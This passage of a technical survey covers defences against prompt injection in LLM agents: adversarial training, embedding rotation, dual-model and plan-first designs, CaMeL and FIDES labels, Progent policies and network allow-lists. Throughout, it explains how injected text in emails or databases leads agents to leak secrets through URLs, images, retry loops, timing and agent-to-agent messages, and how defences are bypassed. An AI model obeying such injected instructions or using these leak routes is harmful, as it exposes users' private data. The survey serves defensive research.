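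On two newer models, the strongest attacks succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, and 1% and 8% of the time against SecAlign. That test was narrow, with one injected demand. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used more varied tasks and injections, and the gradient attack scored above 0.80 against StruQ and up to 0.72 against SecAlign, where 1 means every attack succeeds.

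SecAlign also made models work worse as agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, because SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the trained model sometimes returned an empty reply. The researchers changed the training to put about half of the injections at the start of the data and to use the model's own earlier answers as targets instead of answers from an older model.

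With both changes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 15.5% with either change alone and 59.8% with no defence. Static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. The training data contained no agent tasks, so the protection carried over from simple question answering to tool use. However, the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues almost always succeeded against this model.

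*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) improves the training pairs by running a short program for each of two competing text-processing instructions. The programs produce the right and wrong answers, so a language model doesn't have to write them.

### Measuring the separation

Such methods can be compared using the separation score that Zverev and colleagues proposed and calculated from 9,160 test cases like the question about crows. For each model, they also report utility, the share of probes the model answers when the probes are among the instructions. Separation is the share of those answered probes that the model ignores when they are among the data.

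Neither number is enough alone. Among the untreated models, Gemma-2B had the highest separation, 73.2%, but it answered only 36.7% of the probes when it was supposed to. The table gives averages for seven small open models.

| Treatment | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Prompt wording chosen by testing | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by gradient search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
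| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly solved the separation problem on this test, but the fine-tuned models carried out far fewer legitimate instructions. Meta-SecAlign's later results suggest that better training data can avoid much of that loss. Careful prompt wording raised GPT-4's separation from 20.8% to 95.3% with no loss of utility. However, GPT-4 had helped write the test, and it still answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored.

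The probes are harmless questions that nobody optimised against the model. A high score therefore means that a model rarely obeys stray instructions, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who searches for instructions it will obey.

### Changing how the network represents data

A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A word normally has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the source from context. Instructional segment embedding, an earlier method, adds to each embedding a learned list of numbers that depends on the source of the text.

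Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees instead:

(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

The rotation makes each data token's embedding perpendicular to the embedding the same token would have as an instruction. It preserves the distances between data tokens, and therefore how their meanings relate. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker cannot undo the rotation by typing a fake marker.

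The researchers then fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 51,800 ordinary instructions and answers that included no attacks. Separation rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models without rotation, and utility barely changed. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injected text and from 45% to 36% on another. The effect varied widely. In one test, attack success fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen 3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. Segment embeddings made almost no difference on average.

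A further experiment suggests that the rotation itself caused the improvement. When the researchers left only the injected probe unrotated, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. But even with the best rotation angle, Qwen 3 8B reached a separation score of 71.4%, which means it still answered more than a quarter of the probes it should have ignored.

The tests covered single exchanges with a clear division between instructions and data. An agent also writes notes and tool calls after reading an email, and these go back into its prompt at the next step. The designer would have to decide whether to rotate them, since they may contain the user's plan or the attacker's.

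### Why a learned boundary can give way

A marker or a rotated embedding is one more input to a network that must still understand the email to summarise it. The same network chooses the next tool call, and training only makes the email's words less likely to determine that call. This is weaker protection than an operating system provides when it marks a region of memory as non-executable, because the processor will then not run anything stored there.

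The training procedure has a related limit. Ideally, a developer would choose the model's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over *x* of *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) ]

where *L* is the loss and the inner maximum covers every injection an attacker could write. Chen and colleagues explain that SecAlign replaces this maximum with simple attacks prepared in advance, because the gradient attack takes over half an hour for each example. The trained model is therefore good at resisting text like its training examples, while an attacker can search for text unlike them. The live attacker that Guo and colleagues used comes closer to the maximum, but it too can find only what its strategies and budget allow.

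All these methods also rely on correct labels. Meta-SecAlign assumes that the agent software correctly labels which inputs to trust, so a product that pastes an email into the user's message gets little benefit from the training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that mislabeling becomes more serious as models learn to respect labels, because text under a trusted label then has more influence.

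### What training can contribute

Training has advantages over a fixed rule. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, a trained model can take the payee and the amount from the bill while ignoring a command in it. Training also protects every product that uses the model, including those whose developers have no security staff. Methods such as Meta-SecAlign add no computation when the model runs.

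The remaining failures matter most when an attacker can try repeatedly and a single success does lasting harm. If fifty emails each had an independent 1.9% chance of hijacking an agent, the chance of at least one success would be about 62%. Real attempts are not independent, which would probably lower this figure, but an attacker could also use stronger attacks than the static ones used to measure the 1.9% rate.

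Training the model to tell instructions from data may be enough protection for an assistant that only writes summaries for its user to read. An operator whose assistant can send mail or make payments also needs limits that hold when the model follows injected instructions. Wallace and colleagues expected agents to need safeguards outside the model, and Chen and colleagues recommend combining Meta-SecAlign with restrictions on what an agent can do.

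## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's plan

Training makes a model less likely to obey a command in an email, but the command still reaches the model that chooses the next tool call. Some designers instead assume that a model will sometimes obey what it reads, and arrange the software so that an email's text cannot determine which tools the agent calls, which arguments it passes or who receives the user's data.

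Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base these designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Their paper, which Willison reviewed in a post of the same title, describes six patterns that follow this principle. Each prevents the agent from doing some tasks that an unrestricted agent could do.

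An attacker who writes to the mailbox in the running example can try to change the plan by adding a call the user never asked for, such as the web fetch. The attacker can also keep the planned calls but change an argument, such as the recipient of a message, or leak private data by getting it into a call the user did ask for.

### A plan written before the mail arrives

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes the list of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. For the request to summarise the day's unread mail, the list is to read the mail, summarise it and show the summary. The agent encounters the attacker's hidden line in the first step, after the list is complete. The list contains no search for a security code and no web fetch, so an agent that keeps to it does neither.

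The pattern protects only what the plan has fixed. In an example Willison takes from the paper, a user asks an agent to send the day's schedule to their boss, and the agent plans to read the calendar and then email a stated address. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of that email but not its recipient. If the plan instead had the agent look up the address in a shared document, anyone who could edit the document could redirect the email.

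The system also has to stop the agent from making tool calls outside its plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows a summary. The plan doesn't include fetching a page, but the model that writes the summary still has the fetch tool. After reading an attacker's email, it can call that tool between two planned steps, with the account number in the URL.

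Dongol's remedy is a fence, a rule by which a monitor outside the model withdraws tools during the run. The fence's position matters. Suppose an agent must read an email and a secret, and the fence withdraws the tool for sending messages.

| Order of steps | What an injected instruction can still send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, withdraw the tool | The secret, before the tool goes |
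| Read the email, withdraw the tool, read the secret | Private data already in memory, for example from an earlier session |
| Withdraw the tool, read the email, read the secret | Nothing through this tool |

Dongol proves that a fence is sufficient for any plan if it withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. An agent with such a fence leaks only what it would leak if its model never obeyed the attacker. The proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL has verified the argument.

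The theorem requires that each injected instruction lead to a single call, and that when the model obeys not depend on a secret or on the monitor's refusals. It assumes the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The fence does not help if an injected instruction can overwrite a stored value that the plan later sends. Dongol also leaves out tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

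A fence also means the assistant can no longer use some tools that the user needs. For example, it cannot reply to an email it has read if the fence removes its sending tool. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call would pass the security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

### One model to plan and another to read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way for the planning model to keep directing the work while outside text arrives. A privileged model receives the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them stands a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools and stores each result in a named variable. In the mailbox example, the work proceeds as follows:

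1. The privileged model requests the unread mail. The controller fetches the five messages and stores them as VAR1, and the privileged model receives only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the messages into the quarantined model's prompt and stores its reply as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which may follow it but cannot search the mailbox or fetch a page. The plan made from the user's request does not change.

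This works only if the quarantined model's free text stays out of the privileged model's prompt. Willison allows one exception, for output the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. If the user wants urgent mail moved to a folder, the quarantined model can answer "urgent" or "not urgent" for each message, and the controller can reject any other answer. An attacker can still get their message into the urgent folder, but cannot pass a command to the privileged model.

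The attacker can still influence the content of VAR2. If one of the five messages contains the security code, the quarantined model can leak the code through an image address in its summary, as in SearchLeak. Willison therefore wants assistants to show links and images only if they match an approved list. Even with a plain-text summary, the attacker could try to persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

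The pattern does not protect arguments either. Suppose the user asks the assistant to message Bob at the address he posted in a team channel. The privileged model plans this correctly, and the quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who can post in the channel can make the quarantined model extract a different address, and the controller will use it.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". His main worry was complexity, because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

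### Narrower patterns for simpler jobs

Some agents can use the even simpler action-selector pattern, in which the model chooses an action, such as sending the user to a certain web page, and never receives the result. Because the agent reads no tool results, instructions injected into them cannot affect it, but it also cannot summarise mail.

The map-reduce pattern suits work on many separate documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of finding invoices and sending them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only true or false, and the files marked true go on to the next step. A hostile file can cause a wrong verdict on itself, but it cannot affect the verdict on any other file.

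Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to grant a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer from the results.

The security of all these patterns depends on how much text they let through. For coding agents, the paper suggests having a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a formal description, with method names limited to 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is strict enough, because a 30-character name can read like a command to delete files.

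### Labels on every value

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends the two-model pattern to protect arguments and data. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, who built on it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and passes untrusted text to the quarantined model when the program requires it.

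The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a three-step plan similar to the request to message Bob. The program reads a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends him the text "Meeting at 3pm". An operator can add a policy requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted source.

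| Value | Where it came from | May it be the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the message | The user's request | Yes, as far as its source goes |
| Posts in the channel | Anyone who can post there | No |
| Address extracted from the posts | The channel, through the quarantined model | No |

The interpreter denies the call, so the attacker gains nothing by posting a false address. It would also deny the call if the address were really Bob's, because the policy is based on where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The user would have to supply the address or take it from a trusted contact list.

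The readers field helps prevent leaks. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a policy forbids sending an email that contains private data to a recipient who isn't allowed to read that data. The policy matters when the plan includes an outgoing call, because an injected instruction can then change the content of that call without changing the plan.

### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

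FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies labels to an agent that chooses one call at a time instead of writing a program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every message, argument and tool result an integrity label, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. When the agent derives a value from *x* and *y*, the system combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

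Integrity: T ⊔ T = T, and any join that includes U gives U

Readers: *S*(*x*, *y*) = *S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*)

The system gives the model's output the joined label of everything in the prompt, because nobody can reliably trace a sentence in the output back to its source document. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

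FIDES checks two basic policies before a tool call. The first, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls trusted action, allows a call with consequences only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and its sensitive arguments are also trusted. The second, permitted flow, allows a call to send data to recipients *R* only if they are all among the data's permitted readers *S* (*R* ⊆ *S*).

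Suppose the assistant in the mailbox example reads the five messages directly. Its context becomes untrusted, so its attempt to fetch the attacker's address fails trusted action. The fetch also fails permitted flow, because the user is the only listed reader of the security code. But the same rule would stop the assistant from emailing the summary to the user's manager, even if the user had asked for that.

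FIDES therefore hides data from the planning model when reading it would worsen the context's label. The system stores the five messages in a variable, as Willison's controller does, and the planning model passes the variable's name to a quarantined model for summarising. The planning model then calls the mail tool with the manager's address and the name of the variable that contains the summary. It chose the tool and recipient in a trusted context, and the policy allows an untrusted message body.

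The quarantined model can also return an answer of a fixed type. FIDES adds the type to the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text has no such limit. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no influence an important action. The number of answers also matters, because twenty of them can carry a six-digit code. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that a reviewer looking at one run cannot tell this kind of intended exception from a real leak. They also note that Microsoft's evaluation of FIDES did not use the exception.

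The designs compare as follows on the attacker's three aims.

| Design | Changed plan | Changed argument | Leak through a planned call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Stops it, if the software withdraws or refuses other tools | Stops it only for arguments written into the plan | Does not stop it |
| Two models | Stops it | Does not stop it | Limits it by restricting links and images |
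| CaMeL | Stops new steps, though data can choose between steps already in the plan | Stops it where a policy covers the argument | Stops it where a policy covers the recipients, apart from side channels |
| FIDES | Stops calls with consequences after the planning model reads untrusted text | Stops it where a policy covers the argument | Stops it where a policy covers the recipients, apart from side channels |

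### Why a repeated request fails

The safeguard in Reprompt apparently relaxed after one check, but a label can only become stricter. Let *c*ₜ be the label of the agent's context at step *t*, and ℓₜ the label of whatever the agent reads next. Then

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ ⊔ ℓₜ

The joined label is always at least as restrictive as *c*ₜ. If a policy accepts labels only up to some limit π and *c*ₜ is already past it, *c*ₜ₊₁ is too. A call that the monitor refuses because of its context will therefore fail on every later attempt in the same context. Rewording the injected instruction does not help, since the check does not depend on the wording.

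Splitting the secret fails for a similar reason. Each digit of the security code derives from the message that contained it, so each digit has the same permitted readers as the whole code. If the agent disguises the code by adding a key to it, the result has those permitted readers too. Even the attack with ten web pages fails in the simpler form of FIDES, where the planning model reads the mail itself. The address of page 4 contains nothing private, but a model with the code in its prompt chose that address, so the address takes the prompt's label.

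The same rule stops harmless fetches once the planning model has read mail, as Schneider's result predicts. Keeping the mail in variables avoids many of these refusals.

The label also has to last as long as the data. Google's rule for Gemini, by contrast, stopped applying once the user sent another message. Costa and colleagues have the agent software label whatever a tool writes to storage, so a later read returns the label with the data. An instruction planted in an assistant's memory, as in CoSnitch, would then still count as untrusted in the next conversation.

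### Flows that the labels miss

A side channel leaks information that no one sends as data. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not close all side channels. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves from one place to another but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. An attacker who can see the order of the agent's tool calls may therefore learn something from it. Their model also excludes the timing of calls and the length of network packets. Full noninterference would cover the agent's choices too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any call with public effects after a call that might have read a secret.

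Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in CaMeL. Its interpreter blocks a program that sends an email directly if a bank balance exceeds some threshold, because the decision to send depends on a secret. But a program can also pass the secret through two flags, A and B, which both start as true and public:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, set A to false.
2. If A is true, set B to false.
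3. If B is true, send an email.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A becomes false, and the interpreter labels it secret | The interpreter skips the line, and A stays true and public |
| 2 | The interpreter skips the line, and B stays true and public | B becomes false and stays public |
| 3 | The email goes out | No email goes out |

B ends up equal to the secret, but its label is public in both cases because the interpreter raises a variable's label only when it runs the line that changes that variable. An attacker who controls only the data cannot add these lines to the plan, so the leak can happen only if the plan already has this structure or the planner has read the attacker's text.

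The other gap is in the software around the interpreter, and here repetition does help the attacker. When a policy blocks a plan, CaMeL tries again in an ordinary loop that carries no labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Labels on the data don't prevent this, because the result of the check leaves the system unlabeled. A single bit would do little harm, and most systems of this kind tolerate it, but the loop lets an attacker collect bits until the whole secret is out.

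To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved its guarantees with a proof checker. Its interpreter stops the run when code that depends on a secret tries to change a part of the conversation labelled public. Stopping is itself visible, so they also bound what an observer can learn from it. Let μ and ν be the visible outcomes of an agent under two different secrets, div the probability that a run does not finish, and Δ the statistical distance between the outcomes. Then

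Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ( div(μ) + div(ν) ) / 2

If the agent fails to finish 4% of the time under one secret and 10% under the other, the distance is at most 7%. An agent that always finishes reveals nothing through its labelled outputs. The theorem does not cover running time.

Dongol shows that timing can leak a private value even with a strict check. Suppose a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private value slightly earlier. The monitor allows the early message only if the private value is identical to the approved reply. An attacker learns nothing about the private value from the message's content alone, but can learn it by noticing that the message arrived a step early.

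### Labels that are wrong at the source

All labelling starts with someone or something deciding which data to trust. Narisetty and colleagues call this decision the trusted base and consider it poorly specified. Nearly every design trusts the user's own message, so if the user pastes in text from a hostile web page, the planning model will plan to carry out any instructions in it. Willison raised this problem when he proposed the two-model pattern.

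This can happen even if users paste nothing. A planner that treats the prompt box as trusted would also have followed the text in Reprompt's link, regardless of how the system handled the labels afterwards.

The damage then depends on how the operator combines the policies. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if the call satisfies either trusted action or permitted flow, so a user can deliberately share a private file with a new person. But if pasted text tells the assistant to email the latest security code to an outside address, that call also passes, because its context and recipient are both trusted. If the operator required both policies, permitted flow would still stop the email, but the user would need a further step to share the file.

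Developers can also forget a label. Narisetty and colleagues report that in FIDES a missing label defaults to trusted, so a new tool that returns unlabelled web pages would expose the planner to them. A safer default would treat unlabelled data as untrusted and private. This would cause more refusals until someone added the labels, but a developer would notice those refusals, whereas nobody may notice a missing label that lets an attack through.

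### Who writes the policies

A monitor that follows labels perfectly still needs rules about which flows to allow. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the work of writing these rules by sorting tools into a few kinds. Tools without consequences need no policy, tools with consequences get the trusted action policy, and tools that send data out get the either-or rule. They argue that these two policies are enough for most practical cases, including the benchmarks they used. Someone still has to sort the tools and record who may read each document, and a company's existing file permissions may not match what its staff would want an agent to share.

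Dongol's criterion, relative security, can be used to judge an agent without listing the permitted disclosures for each task. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent passes if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

In one of Dongol's examples, a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects a command to send the calendar learns nothing he couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting, so the assistant passes. If the assistant can also see a password reset code and an injected instruction makes it include the code in its reply, it fails, because no meeting request would have made the reference agent send the code. Noninterference would reject the assistant in both cases.

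The criterion can't detect when the user's own request discloses too much, because the reference agent discloses the same information. It also requires a plan made before the agent reads untrusted data, so Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. The criterion covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injected instruction that deletes a file without revealing anything.

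### Planning without seeing the data

Keeping untrusted text from the planner is easiest when the plan does not depend on that text. Costa and colleagues call a task *t* data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer solve it whatever the data turns out to be. With *D* as the set of possible starting data and ⟦*t*⟧*d* as the set of action sequences that solve the task for data *d*, the condition is

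⋂ over *d* in *D* of ⟦*t*⟧*d* ≠ ∅

Sending three emails to a colleague meets this condition if the agent passes them on by name, but working through a to-do list does not, because the tools the agent needs depend on the items in the list.

In CaMeL, the planner writes the code that handles a tool's result before the tool has run, so it needs to know the result's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues, like CaMeL's developers before them, had to add full descriptions of return formats to the tools in their tests. They consider this a modest amount of work that a developer does once for each set of tools.

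The deeper difficulty is that some necessary steps become clear only after a tool returns its result. An ordinary agent can then add a step, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. This caused most of the task failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. In several other failures, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program then continued with the wrong data because it had no check for this.

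FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and read it, but the context counts as untrusted from then on. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that opens variables more carefully. Its planning model receives the policies and the current labels, and must justify opening a variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which changes the data's label to trusted. For an email containing ten tasks, the user checks one email instead of approving ten calls.

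Endorsement relies on the user to recognise an attack, and the user may miss a line in white text. Prudentia has no matching option to declare private data public. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues prefer to ask the user about each outgoing call.

### Agents that pass messages to other agents

Labels protect an agent only as far as its own software carries them. In many newer systems, a coordinating agent gives parts of a task to specialised agents and treats each one as a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent runs CaMeL.

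A coordinator agent had the task of sending a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It asked a database agent for the applicants, had a quarantined model summarise them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary. An injected instruction in the database was to send the data to an outside email address. Neither the coordinator nor the database agent changed its plan, because neither planning model read the instruction. But the coordinator put the summary, with the instruction still in it, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, and its planning model added an email to the attacker.

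Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent had labelled untrusted became trusted when it reached the next. They also prove that if users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another, then any system of two or more agents with an untrusted tool has some request that lets outside text shape an agent's plan.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into a message that the receiving planner reads and a set of named variables that it can use but not read. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its labels when it passes between agents. In the example, the notification agent would receive a message telling it to send the attached content to the colleague, with the summary in a variable. Its planner would write the same plan whether or not the summary contained an attack. In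 their tests, every attack that still succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately did so because of boundary laundering, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

Outside text can still influence which of a plan's existing branches a multi-CaMeL system follows. If a program assigns one job when a tool returns a certain value and another job otherwise, anyone who controls that value can choose the job. Multi-CaMeL also uses CaMeL's interpreter, so if the interpreter misses a label on a skipped line, tool output could get into a message that should contain none.

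The design covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent has one parent and starts every call with no memory of earlier calls. If a specialised agent kept its conversation between jobs, results from an earlier job could influence a later plan. Systems in which agents share a memory or message each other freely have no single place where an interpreter could separate instructions from data, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave them to future work.

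## Limiting the actions, destinations and sequences open to an agent

Labels work only if the agent's software tracks every value from its source to its use, which often means rebuilding the agent. A developer can get part of the protection with less work by restricting what the agent can do, without limiting what it reads. The restrictions can apply to single tool calls, to the servers an agent can reach, or to the order of its steps.

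### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a written policy. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed recipient or a maximum amount. A call goes through only if at least one rule allows it and none forbids it, so Progent refuses any call that no rule covers.

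In the mailbox example, a policy for the user's request would let the assistant read the day's unread mail and do nothing else. The attacker's hidden line may still lead the model to request the web fetch, but no rule allows it, so Progent blocks it. Progent checks every call, so repeating the request does not help. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason and an instruction to continue the user's task, so it can still write the summary.

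### Who writes the rules

A single policy for every request would be too loose, because an assistant needs the mail-sending tool when its user asks it to write to Alice but not when it is summarising mail. Progent therefore uses two layers of rules. People write generic rules that hold for every task, such as a company's ban on certain recipients. A language model then writes a policy for each task, using only the user's request and the list of tools.

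An agent sometimes learns what a task requires only while working on it. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice, and the policy changes during the task.

| What the agent has learned | Change to the policy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Applies automatically |
| The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Also allow reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | An approver |
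| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow Slack posts only to "alice" | Applies automatically |
| One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker | None, or a proposal to allow sending mail if the policy model has been fooled | An approver, if there is a proposal |

Before each update, Progent prompts the policy model to judge whether the latest call could justify a change, without including the call's result. The model receives the result only if it answers yes.

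The division between automatic changes and those that need approval follows a fixed test. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ narrows the old one if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If there is none, Progent applies the update. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink:

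*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The solver compares only the rules, so it detects any expansion of what they allow, even if an injected instruction has misled the policy model.

The guarantee does not cover permissions the approver has already accepted. In the example, the second policy allows posts to anyone on Slack until the agent has learned the user's name there. An attacker whose text arrived during that period could use the permission without any expansion. Progent also applies narrowings automatically, so a fooled policy model could remove permissions that the task needs, and the agent would then need approval to get them back.

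*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. Its guarantees depend on correct and complete handwritten rules, and an attack inside a tool result might cause an update that relaxes them. The solver largely answers the second objection, if the approver recognises a bad expansion. The first still applies to the generic rules, because a generic rule that allows a tool overrides the task policy. In their AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used generic rules to allow harmless read-only tools for every task. An operator who treated web fetches as harmless read-only tools would leave an attacker a way to send data out.

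### What Progent's figures measure

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent's utility about the same. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Handwritten rules reduced the success rate on that benchmark to zero.

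Shi and colleagues also varied how Progent handled updates on AgentDojo.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written from the user's request and never updated | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline attack success rate of 1.0% comes from runs in which the software approved every expansion, so the solver's check never stopped anything. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. The result depends mainly on how well the policy model wrote its rules and does not test monotonic confinement. The rate was slightly lower when the software refused every expansion.

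The 2.5% in the second row shows that some attacks needed no expansion, because the first policy already permitted the attacker's call. Updating the policy probably helped by narrowing permissions that were too broad. The 0% in the last row depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that a reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or accept an attacker's address. They did not recruit users to test this.

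They also tried three adaptive attacks, including injected instructions that told the policy model to allow more tools. Attack success rose only marginally, even though every expansion of the allowed tools was still approved automatically. Narisetty and colleagues found a similar fall in attack success in a small independent test, though the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

Progent does not cover attacks that use only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo tasks in which the attacker persuades the agent to recommend a particular hotel, because no rule on tools can distinguish a manipulated choice from an honest one. Progent also does not check the text of the agent's answer, so it would not stop a leak through a link or image in a summary. It cannot yet handle agents that click on a screen, because a click is specified by coordinates rather than by a named argument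 such as an email recipient.

### Limits on destinations

Whoever writes a rule on tool calls has to anticipate how a program might send data. A coding agent can open a connection in many ways through one command-line tool, and in Claude Code, a long command could conceal a program that the deny rules forbade. A sandbox that restricts network access can block the connection itself, however the agent wrote the command.

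OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a settings screen where a developer can grant Codex network access, set an allow-list of permitted domains, and choose the permitted HTTP methods, the types of request that a program can make to a web server. Limiting Codex to requests that retrieve pages would stop it from uploading a file in the ordinary way, but it could still send out a security code in the address of a retrieval request. The list of domains therefore matters more than the list of methods.

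An allow-list is a fixed rule and needs no judgement about the content of a request. But an attacker can still receive data through a permitted domain in several ways:

- The permitted site can redirect the request elsewhere. The sandbox can close this gap by checking each new address before following it.
- The permitted service can fetch an address on request, as Bing did in SearchLeak. The operator then has to remove the service from the list or block that function.
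- The attacker can have an account on the permitted service. If an agent may post to a file-sharing site, the attacker can tell it to put the data in a public folder there. The domain is the approved one throughout, so a rule would have to specify the account or folder as well.

For administrators who connect ChatGPT to outside services, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* bases its advice on who can see the effect of an action. It recommends against write actions, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. It treats write actions as a medium risk when only trusted people can see the results. Read actions are less useful for sending data out, though they can supply the private data that an attacker wants.

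An agent can also reveal a secret by choosing among harmless pages on the attacker's site, as in ZombieAgent. If the attacker runs an approved site, that site would still receive every choice. Having the agent read stored copies of pages stops the leak because the attacker's server gets no request, but search results may then be out of date or missing.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

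An operator can also limit which kinds of access an agent combines. Willison (2026) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three for a leak, because the untrusted text carries the instruction and the outward channel delivers the private data to the attacker. A designer who cannot make the model reliable can instead remove one of the three.

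Which one to remove depends on the job.

| Job | What the designer can remove | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a mailbox | The way out | Replies, live web pages, and links or images in the summary |
| Researching a topic on the public web | Private data | Answers that draw on the user's files or past conversations |
| Answering questions about documents that the company wrote itself | Untrusted text | Incoming mail, web pages and customers' files |

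A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so the only thing to remove is the agent's means of sending data out. The second row also requires turning off memory, because memory can supply personal details, as it did in the leak through Claude's fetch tool.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports an attack that worked 50% of the time in testing. The user asked ChatGPT to research their emails about a new employee process. One email, written as a colleague's friendly follow-up, told the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. OpenAI argues that classifiers do badly on such messages because identifying them is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

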